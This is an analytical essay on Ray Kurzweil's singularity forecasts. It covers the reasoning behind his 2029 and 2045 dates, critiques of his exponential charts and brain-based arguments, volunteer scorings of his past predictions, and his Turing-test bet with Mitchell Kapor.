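In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and that machines the size of a personal computer would do so by 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

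Kurzweil based his software forecast mainly on brain research. He wrote that the resolution and speed of brain scanning were doubling every year, and that scientists already had working models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within two decades, so that programmers could then copy the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.

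The two-decade estimate is a judgement about how fast a science will move. Kurzweil can't derive it from a curve, because nobody has a scale for how much of the brain people understand. The 2029 date also predates this timetable. Kurzweil's first book, from around 1990, put machines indistinguishable from people in the first half of the twenty-first century. His 1999 book grouped its forecasts under four years, 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so anything he expected in about thirty years had to go under 2029. The exact year may owe as much to that book's layout as to any calculation.

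### Where 2045 comes from

The 2045 date does rest on a calculation. In the third chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. That equals ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each, slightly more than everyone alive. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would buy a billion of these $1,000 units annually. Together, one year's units would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times as many as all human brains. Kurzweil thought this would be a profound and disruptive transformation, so he put the singularity in 2045.

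Nothing in the calculation makes a billion the right threshold. Kurzweil could have chosen a million or a trillion, and at one doubling a year, either would have moved the date by ten years. His own figure has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, but more recently he has said a millionfold. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, but a thousandfold change in the prediction should have some effect on the date, and he has kept it at 2045.

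The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. To go from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing per dollar has to double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. The table shows what happens if doubling takes longer.

| Doubling time | Delay if the brain needs 100 times more computing | Year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ (starting from 10¹⁶ in 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 years | 2045 |
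| 12 months | 7 years | 2053 |
| 16 months | 9 years | 2064 |
| 24 months | 13 years | 2086 |

An error in the hardware trend has a limited effect on the 2029 date, where software was always the main doubt, but it can move the 2045 date by decades. In 2001, Kurzweil's own formula put the 10²⁶ mark at 2049.

Kurzweil has an answer to the worry that people could never keep up such a pace. In his 2005 book he argued that machines will take over the designing, and that their self-improvement is "exactly what is predicted by" his formula for acceleration. On this view, the intelligence explosion continues the old curve, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to break the curve. Kurzweil's version requires a remarkable coincidence, because the machines would have to speed up research by just enough to stay on the curve that human engineers had set.

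### The missing knee

A graph of exponential growth in Kurzweil's 2005 book labels the point where the line seems to take off "Knee of curve". Kurzweil wrote in the book that technology was just reaching this knee, but he gave up the idea in his reply to Kelly. The knee's position depends on the scale of the graph, so it doesn't mark a real change in the growth.

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart whose vertical axis stops at 160, as Kurzweil's does, the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height in year 4 and appears to shoot up soon afterwards. If the axis runs to 160,000 instead, the curve reaches a tenth of the height in year 14, and now year 4 looks completely flat. In symbols,

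a·e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) · a·e^(kt)

Waiting s years multiplies every value on an exponential curve by the same number, e^(ks). Relabeling the vertical axis undoes this, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) points out that the knee always appears near the right-hand edge of the plot, which makes people think it has only just happened. It quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed that if you redraw the graph five years later, the knee will have moved five years too.

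Kurzweil's favourite illustration suggests a better version of his point. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. When they cover less than 1 per cent of it the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the lake is full and the fish are dead. Here there really is a critical moment, because the lake has a fixed size. In the same way, exponential growth in computing could have a critical moment when machines pass the human brain. That rescues the idea of a turning point, but it makes everything depend on the comparison with the brain and nothing on the shape of the curve. (The lilies also stop growing when the lake is full, so Kurzweil's example of an exponential is really an S-curve.)

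### The chart that always points to now

Kurzweil's most ambitious chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Two billion years separate the first life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

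In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about AI, pointed out that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly generalised the point on his website, The Technium, arguing that any chart of this type will show a singularity at time zero, which is whenever the chart is drawn.

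On these axes, a straight line means roughly that the wait after each event is a fixed fraction of the time from that event to the present. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by the next one 500 years later, and an event ten years ago by the next one five years later. The waits shrink to nothing at the present day. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date T at which it becomes infinite is the date the chart was drawn, so a historian who drew it in 1900 would have found a singularity in 1900.

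The line is also quite hard to avoid. The next event on a list must already have happened, so the wait between two events can never be longer than the time since the earlier one. That rules out half of the chart. Anyone who lists about three events from each tenfold stretch of time (three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on) and spaces them evenly on the logarithmic scale will get a perfectly straight line, whatever the events are.

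Kurzweil replied to both critics that one can't extend a line on such a chart into the future, because its logarithmic time axis counts back from the present. To make a forecast, he said, one should plot growth against ordinary time and check that nothing will stop it. He is right about that, so the chart can't support a forecast. At most, it shows that change sped up in the past.

Even that depends on the choice of events. The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked events to fit the trend. The chart follows the branch of life that leads to humans, counting mammals, then primates, then apes as separate breakthroughs. One could divide the ancestry of cows just as finely. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asks why the chart includes the personal computer but leaves out spaceflight and the Moon landings.

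Kurzweil had tried to answer this charge in his 2005 book, before Myers made it. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the events fell close to the same line. So did the 28 milestones into which the physicist Theodore Modis had condensed the lists. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to get the result he wanted, but it is much weaker as evidence about history, because the compilers were all looking back from roughly the same period. The lists were also not entirely independent of the analysis, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own.

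Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, made his own list of great events, in which the gaps kept halving so that the events converged on about 2040. He then wondered whether the pattern came from the way people remember history rather than from history itself. People remember last year in more detail than a year in their childhood, and history books may likewise cover recent centuries in more detail than distant ones. If so, the past will always seem to have accelerated towards the present, and adding more lists won't remove the bias because they all share it.

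Schmidhuber's suspicion doesn't apply to Kurzweil's figures for computing per dollar, which come from prices and speeds, not from anyone's memory. Recent progress in AI doesn't support the events chart, because even if language models turn out to be very important, they can't show that someone in 2005 measured the previous four billion years correctly. Defenders of Kurzweil would do best to drop the chart, since neither of his dates relies on it.

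### How long can the successors keep coming?

Modis rejected the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from his milestones. In his view, nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long, and real growth processes follow S-curves. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves, but he thinks the chain of successive technologies will keep rising for centuries, while Modis thinks it will level off too. Data from the early part of an S-curve can't settle the dispute because they look nearly exponential, as the earlier table of growth curves showed.

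Modis therefore looked for new milestones after 2000. If milestones were arriving faster and faster, several more on the scale of the transistor or the internet should have appeared soon after that year, but he saw none. Kurzweil's own numbers allow a similar check. He claimed that the rate of major innovations doubles every decade, and the last gap on his chart is the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. If the rate kept doubling, about a dozen innovations of that size should have followed between 1991 and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Smartphones, gene editing and language models might qualify, but it is hard to name twelve.

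The AI boom weakens Modis's objection. In 2010 he could say that great milestones had stopped appearing, but a list made today would surely include the AI systems of the 2020s. Still, one milestone, however large, doesn't show acceleration the way a dozen at ever shorter intervals would, and there is no agreed rule for counting milestones.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raise a more general doubt in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They note that other technologies have followed S-curves, and that when one levels off, a new technology sometimes takes over but progress sometimes hits a limit. Passenger aircraft, for example, got faster for half a century, but Concorde retired in 2003 and no faster airliner has replaced it. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* similarly complains that the book's many rising charts leave out technologies that did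 not follow Kurzweil's law.

Kurzweil answers that information technologies still have a great deal of room to improve. He reckons that the physical limits on how much computing matter and energy can do won't hold them back this century. That may be so, but limits can also be practical. Fares, fuel and noise, rather than the laws of physics, kept airliners from going faster than Concorde.

Money is a likely limit on computing. The double exponential in Kurzweil's model depends on spending continuing to grow exponentially, and much of the recent progress in AI came from spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Computing per dollar was growing far more slowly, so developers must have made up most of the difference by buying more hardware and running it for longer. Kurzweil deserves some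 credit for describing this in his second feedback loop, but the loop can't run at that speed for long. If spending starts at 1 per cent of the world's output and doubles every year, it exceeds that entire output in under seven years.

Russell and Norvig also point out that faster computers may not help much if the problem is hard enough. In some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items. Nobody knows whether building a superintelligence is a problem of this sort. The evidence from language models is mixed. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting text falls very slowly as its training gets bigger. By their formula, halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. But modest reductions in that error have brought large gains in what the models can do, so exponential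 growth in computing has improved them much more than one would expect from the formula alone.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the software step in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these likely by 2045.

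Paul Allen's main reason for doubting Kurzweil's timeline was what he called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes him and Greaves as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Each answer reveals more detail to explain.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already explained how such a brake could cancel exponential progress. Kurzweil likes to cite the Human Genome Project, which seemed hopelessly slow at first but finished on time because the sequencing machines kept improving. However, the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first. Suppose each 1 per cent of a problem takes ten times as much work as the one before. If research tools double in power every year, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years, so scientists advance by 1 per cent every 3.3 years and need more than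 three centuries to finish. Understanding grows only linearly even though the tools improve exponentially. The tenfold figure is only illustrative, but the outcome depends on how fast research gets harder, as Solomonoff's infinity point did.

*Kurzweil responds* (2011) replies that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's more substantial defence was that the brain is simpler than it looks. The human genome contains the brain's design, and he estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes because it is so repetitive. That would make the design about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, whose detail comes from growth and learning. If there is so little to discover, the brain's complexity can't slow research forever.

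Myers thought an earlier version of this argument showed a basic misunderstanding of biology. Genes specify proteins, and a brain grows out of the way those proteins behave together in living cells over many years. Anyone who wanted to get from the genome to a brain would have to work out all of that too. Kurzweil protested that he had allowed two decades, not one, for learning the brain's basic principles. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the number made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond "exponential growth".

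Myers is right that a short description need not be easy to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for more than two thousand years without exhausting it. The record of brain research since 2011 favours Allen. In 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even if the largest complete map doubled in size every year after 2024, it would not cover a human brain until about 2043. A map also doesn't by itself explain how a brain works. Biologists have had the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully predict its behaviour.

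But Allen's conclusion looks far weaker than it did in 2011, because AI developers built something from scratch, the route he had least reason to expect. Modern language models are based on a general idea from the brain, many simple units with adjustable connections, but developers made them by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without having to understand the brain's several hundred regions. By 2025 such systems were solving problems at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Allen's brake may be real and still not stop AI, just as engineers built aircraft without knowing how a bird's muscles work.

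Some of Kurzweil's reasoning has held up rather well. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define a language model, and training then fills in billions of numbers, so a simple design can produce something very complicated by learning. In 2001 he also wrote that researchers would train massively parallel neural networks to read, and then have computers read all of the world's literature, which is close to what happened. But the main reason he gave for his AI forecast has held up much less well than the forecast itself. He called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario" and offered his study of the brain as the proof that the software would arrive in time.

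This changes what we can learn from his hardware estimate. He estimated how much computing it takes to run a mind and when an ordinary person could afford it. Training a language model is a different task with a far larger budget. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. A brain that performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second would do about half that many in thirty years. The figures roughly match, and one could argue that machines began to show broad abilities once their training approached the scale of a human upbringing. But on the low estimate of the brain's speed, the same training equals thousands of years of brain activity. On either estimate, the developers did not have to wait until $1,000 could buy a brain's worth of computing.

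### Nanobots and the merger of minds

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends on nanobots, robots built at the scale of molecules and no bigger than blood cells. In the 2005 book, he predicts that billions of them will enter the brain through its capillaries, communicate with neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and connect biological thinking to a much larger artificial mind. In his 2001 essay, he had expected nanobots to be working by 2030 and brain scanning to be one of their main uses.

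Kurzweil calculates 2045 from the number of computers that the world will build in a year, and he would get the same date if none of them were ever put inside a person's head. He has no measured trend for the merger of humans and computers like the one he has for computing per dollar.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. At that rate, an implant in 2045 would have about 8,000. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil likes to assume, it would reach one electrode per neuron in about 2050. He may not need that many, and newer probes have improved faster than the old trend, but neither rate gives a particular reason to pick 2045.

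Another objection, from the neuroscientist David Linden, is that the brain has no room for nanobots to move around in. A robot the size of a blood cell can travel through a capillary, but the gaps between brain cells are a few hundred times narrower, so it would have to stay inside the blood vessels and exchange signals with individual neurons through the vessel wall. Linden also thought Kurzweil confused data about the brain, which may well grow exponentially, with understanding of it, which has grown much more slowly.

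The advances in AI since 2023 do little to answer these objections, because progress in data-centre software is little evidence of progress on tiny machines for the bloodstream. Kurzweil's best reply is that human-level AI would do decades of engineering in a few years. That could be true of the design, but however quickly the devices were designed, doctors would still have to test them in living people and wait to see whether they caused harm over time.

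## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

Published scores for Kurzweil's predictions run from 7 per cent to 94 per cent, and the highest is his own. Volunteers rated between 30 and 42 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, and another group gave him 24 per cent for 2019. Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting, and most of the rest comes from Kurzweil's generous marking, which sometimes contradicts the evidence he cites.

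Most assessments of Kurzweil's predictions focus on his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Its chapter on 2009 is the best test because he wrote it about ten years ahead and its concrete claims about computers, schools, medicine and war can now be checked.

### The scorings

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong to him. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and sent a tally, which *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reproduces. He rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. He rated three of the other six partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. By his count, 102 of the 108, or 94 per cent, were correct or essentially correct.

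The better-known figure of 86 per cent comes from a longer analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Kurzweil counted 147 predictions and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He again added the top two groups, which gives 127 out of 147. All 147 predictions come from one book and concern one year, though Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has presented them as the predictions Kurzweil has made since the 1990s.

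The two tallies cover the same book's predictions for the same year, so the most likely reason for the higher number is that Kurzweil cut the text into smaller pieces. In the longer analysis, one passage about a personal computer that translates phone calls becomes four predictions: the computer translates, it also serves as a phone, phone calls are mostly wireless, and they include moving images. Compared with the January tally, the longer analysis has 26 more predictions marked entirely correct, 14 more marked partially correct, one fewer marked essentially correct, and the same number of failures, and his score is eight points lower.

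Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he had seen, so in 2012 he drew ten of the chapter's 63 paragraphs at random. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. To avoid relying on his own judgement alone, he then recruited volunteers. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported their ratings of 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. His nine direct recruits gave 42 per cent of their ratings to true or weakly true and 46 per cent to false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

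Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, then used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies, alongside the conference at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the volunteer exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Thirty-four people sent in 3,078 ratings between them. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors classed 12 per cent of the predictions as true, 12 per cent as weakly true, 15 per cent as weakly false and 52 per cent as false, and could not decide on the remaining 10 per cent. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

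The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as part of a wider study of futurists. He found 7 per cent of the predictions accurate.

| Scorer | Predictions | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's tally in IEEE Spectrum, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Own verdicts; "a few years late" counts as right | 94% right |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | The same, with "partially correct" left out | 86% right (78% entirely) |
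| Armstrong alone, 2012 | 10 paragraphs for 2009, drawn at random | Anything up to the end of 2011 counts | 5 true or weakly true, 4 false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's nine recruits, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | Five-point scale | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | Five-point scale | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, in Slashdot, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | Five-point scale, judged as of 2019 | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |
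| Luu | A Wikipedia list covering several dates | Own verdicts | 7% accurate |

Only the rows about 2009 bear directly on one another, and even these divide the same chapter into 63, 108, 147 or 172 predictions.

### One prediction under three rules

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing by 2009, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers "and the occasional keyboard" would communicate over short-distance wireless links. Kurzweil marked it correct, citing the spread of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and noted that he had never said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose own office was full of cables, rated it "weakly true".

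The prediction contains six claims. The marks below are rough, because nobody has counted every mouse in use in 2009.

| Claim | Situation in 2009 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Wireless links were spreading fast | 1 |
| Wireless pointing devices | Common, but most mice had a cord | ½ |
| Wireless microphones | Common for phones, but most computer headsets had a cord | ½ |
| Wireless displays | Almost none | 0 |
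| Wireless printers | On sale, but most printers used a cable | ½ |
| Wireless keyboards | Common, but most had a cord | ½ |

People who agree about every device in the table can still score the prediction differently, depending on how they mark it. A lenient marker looks at the direction of change and gives it 100 per cent. A strict marker requires every part to hold and gives it zero, because the displays alone are enough to fail it. Marking each clause separately gives three out of six (50 per cent) with half marks, or one out of six (17 per cent) without them.

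People may disagree about whether this prediction came true. When Armstrong's readers discussed it, one thought microphones were the only clear success, while another had been shopping for headsets and found that most still had wires. The table also doesn't count the word "occasional" against Kurzweil, who expected keyboards to become rare because people would talk to their computers instead.

### Why the scores are so far apart

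Kurzweil often packs several claims into one paragraph, so his score depends heavily on whether each claim is marked separately or the whole paragraph must be right. Suppose each paragraph holds four unrelated claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. He should score about 70 per cent if the claims are marked separately, but only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, if all four must be right. Something similar happened with Armstrong's ten randomly chosen paragraphs. Armstrong scored them at 50 per cent, while a reader who insisted that every part be basically right scored them at 10 to 20 per cent and remarked that marking sentence by sentence would have raised the result.

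But splitting a prediction into separate statements can also make a forecaster look more accurate than he was. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers rated this as two statements. One volunteer, commenting under Armstrong's results, reported marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true, which made the forecast 50 per cent correct even though its only interesting part was wrong.

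Predictions that use words such as "common", "routinely" and "typically" are also hard to score, because these words set no clear threshold. Kurzweil predicted that phones translating between languages would be "commonly used" by 2009. The first popular app for two-way Spanish and English translation came out that October, and Kurzweil argued that "commonly" does not mean "ubiquitously". He also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be commonly used. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, called them a niche product in his critique for IEEE Spectrum. He cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 but only 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil defended the prediction by arguing that most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors already used stacked layers. That was true, but few readers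 in 1999 would have taken the prediction to be about sensors.

Many of the predictions are also related, so they tend to succeed or fail together. At least four of the 147 rest on the idea that people would mostly speak to computers instead of typing, so the failure of that one idea is counted at least four times. Some of the successes are related too. In six of his ten predictions about disabilities, Kurzweil's evidence includes reading software or reading machines from companies he founded. He knew that field better than almost anyone and deserves credit for building the products, but his success there is weak evidence of his foresight in fields where he could not build the product himself.

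Clustering also makes any score less informative about how well Kurzweil will do next time. If a forecaster tends to be right half the time, luck will typically shift the score on 147 unrelated predictions by about 4 percentage points either way, but by about 9 if the 147 express only 30 separate ideas.

Finally, some predictions were easy. At a conference in February 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would have them in their clothing and surroundings. This was literally false, and Rennie pointed out that if smartphones count, it was already true when Kurzweil said it, because the BlackBerry phone had been on sale since 2002. Rennie made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's best-known success, the prediction in his 1990 book of portable computers connected to international networks of libraries and databases. By 1987 the French were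 already looking up phone numbers, buying train tickets and chatting with strangers on almost three million Minitel terminals, which the government gave away to telephone subscribers.

Rennie's examples show that the idea existed, but not that most people believed it. In 1987 *The New York Times* reported that the electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States, and in 1990 about two million people worldwide had internet access. Armstrong ignored how difficult the predictions were, reasoning that old ideas look obvious once they have come true.

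This leaves every percentage in the table without a baseline. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". When a reader asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he admitted it was a subjective impression. Another reader remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred such copies would be more useful than another round of scoring, because they would show how often ordinary readers in 1999 disagreed with Kurzweil and turned out to be wrong.

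### Kurzweil's marking and his replies to critics

In his analysis, Kurzweil sometimes gave different verdicts on the same prediction. He predicted twice that people would create most text by speaking, and marked this partially correct in the part about computers but wrong in the part about education. He also predicted twice that speech translation would be in common use. He cited the same app both times, but marked one version "correct" and the other "essentially correct".

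Kurzweil marked some other predictions correct although his evidence fell short of what he had predicted. One was that volunteers' idle computers, linked over the internet, would together have the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second. His main example was Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, which was running at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of that figure. Another was that "walking machines" would let people with paralysed legs walk and climb stairs. The first device he cited was the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs but doesn't help anyone walk. He also cited a Japanese robotic suit.

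Kurzweil was also fairly lenient about the deadline. He marked his prediction of routine video calls in 2009 correct while conceding that most American mobile carriers did not yet offer them, and part of his evidence was Apple's FaceTime, released in June 2010. Armstrong read Kurzweil's analysis only after finishing his own ten verdicts, and thought Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong acknowledged that this might be hindsight, or that Kurzweil might have meant something different from what he wrote.

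Kurzweil's main complaint about his critics is that they choose the failures. He mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the successes. When Alex Knapp of *Forbes* wrote in 2012 that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate, Kurzweil made the same objection and pointed to his full list of 147. He is right that a handful of chosen failures can't establish a success rate. But Armstrong avoided this problem by drawing his ten paragraphs at random and then having volunteers judge the whole chapter, and Kurzweil's score was still about half of what he had claimed.

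Kurzweil also thinks critics don't know what technology is already on sale. This is probably true in some cases, since few people in 2013 would have remembered which apps appeared in the last weeks of 2009. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a good test: showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many changed their minds. The test would help Kurzweil more with predictions that something would exist than with his many predictions that something would be common, because assessors could remember whether people around them had used a common technology.

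Kurzweil's most interesting reply to his critics is about predictions that come true late. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", because the fastest machines were then running at one or two. Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine called Sequoia for 2012, and Sequoia did start up that year with that peak speed. His prediction was off by a factor of more than ten in speed and by about two and a half years in time. The error in time is the fairer measure for a quantity that grows exponentially. Kurzweil says his critics claim that he is off by decades or centuries, not by a few years.

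That is a good answer to people who think the future he predicts will never arrive, but a weaker defence of his dates, which are what make him unusual. In the same analysis he says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail because of bad timing rather than because they don't work. Rennie used this point against him, arguing that a company that had trusted the 1999 book and launched a speech translator ten years too early could well have gone bankrupt.

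Some of Kurzweil's admirers say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly have come true by 2029. If things take twice as long as he expects, the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should come true around 2039, and those for 2029 around 2059. Armstrong doubts that any single correction will work, and the record so far supports him. Machine conversation is well ahead of the 2059 schedule, while nanotechnology shows no sign of arriving sooner than that. Two of the predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance, came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic.

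### Hits and misses by field

Kurzweil did best with ordinary computing. He predicted that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009, and in the third quarter of 2008 laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He was also right that people would download music, films and books as files and connect to the internet without a cable. In his 1990 book he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. These predictions are correct on a plain reading. He marked 19 of his 26 computer predictions for 2009 entirely correct, which is too many, but a stricter judge would still accept a good number of them.

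Kurzweil did much worse when a prediction depended on people wearing or touching something new. The five predictions on which the 2020 assessors agreed unanimously were all about virtual reality, and they called all five false. These included phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that a caller might seem to be in the room, and artificial touch good enough for medical examinations and sex. The predictions they rated highest were that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a political issue.

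A reader commenting on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions for 2019 were generally better than those about hardware and biology. In 1999, Kurzweil correctly predicted that neural networks would be widely used by 2019, though few specialists at the time would have agreed. He also predicted that carbon nanotube circuits would be common, but chipmakers were still using silicon in 2020.

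Kurzweil's clearest numerical prediction about medicine was wrong. In his 2001 essay he wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. In the United States, life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade. His predictions about cancer are harder to score. In the 1999 book he suggested only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce the disease. But he also wrote a conversation with an imaginary woman from the future, who tells him that such treatments have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. Rennie called this "having it both ways", and Kurzweil could indeed claim credit for a cure without risking a miss.

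Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology have fared badly. He predicted that by 2009 engineers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with their own computers on board. He marked this partially correct because chips had features about 30 nanometres across and scientists could place single atoms, but neither of these is an autonomous machine. He then said that building large objects molecule by molecule would be a technology for the middle to late 2020s. That period has begun, and no factory builds objects this way.

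Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 the economy would have expanded continuously for a decade, led by gains on the stock market. The United States had two recessions in that time, one of them the worst since the 1930s, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies was about 24 per cent lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999. He had no exponential curve for the economy as good as the one for chips, and even a lenient marker could give this forecast little credit.

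Kurzweil was early in predicting that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare by 2009. In 2010 he defended the prediction by pointing to Afghanistan and Pakistan, where drones were important but soldiers and piloted aircraft did most of the fighting. By most estimates, drones have caused the majority of battlefield casualties in Ukraine in the 2020s.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a foundation of the winner's choice. It was the first bet on the Long Now Foundation's website. Kapor argued that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions as well as through words, so a machine would struggle to imitate them under close questioning.

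The bet avoids most of the trouble with the 1999 predictions, because both men agreed on the scoring rules in advance. Three judges each hold typed conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. Afterwards the machine has to pass in two ways:

1. At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
2. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

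The ranking rule is stricter than it looks. If the judges could not tell the computer from a person, they would rank the contestants at random, and the computer would have only slightly better than an even chance of passing this part in any one trial.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a shorter test. Their judges were students and paid online participants. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when the experimenters had told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, they picked it only 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, which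 suggests that some judges were fairly easy to fool.

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result in the same year with a test that had no time limit and followed Alan Turing's original description more closely. All but one of their participants correctly identified the machine. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not fully explain the difference.

Neither experiment settles the bet. Jones and Bergen gave their judges five minutes to split between two candidates, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil's judges get two hours with each. A machine can get by on slang and short answers for five minutes, but two hours gives a judge time to teach it a game, return to something it said earlier, or ask it to explain a joke it has just made. Jones and Bergen's result is still impressive support for Kurzweil, because a machine beat real people at seeming human in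 a short conversation four years before his deadline.

In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an artificial woman called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argues that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". He might lose even if a capable machine exists by the deadline. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being machines, so somebody would have to prepare one to pretend to be human through six hours of questioning and enter it before the end of 2029.

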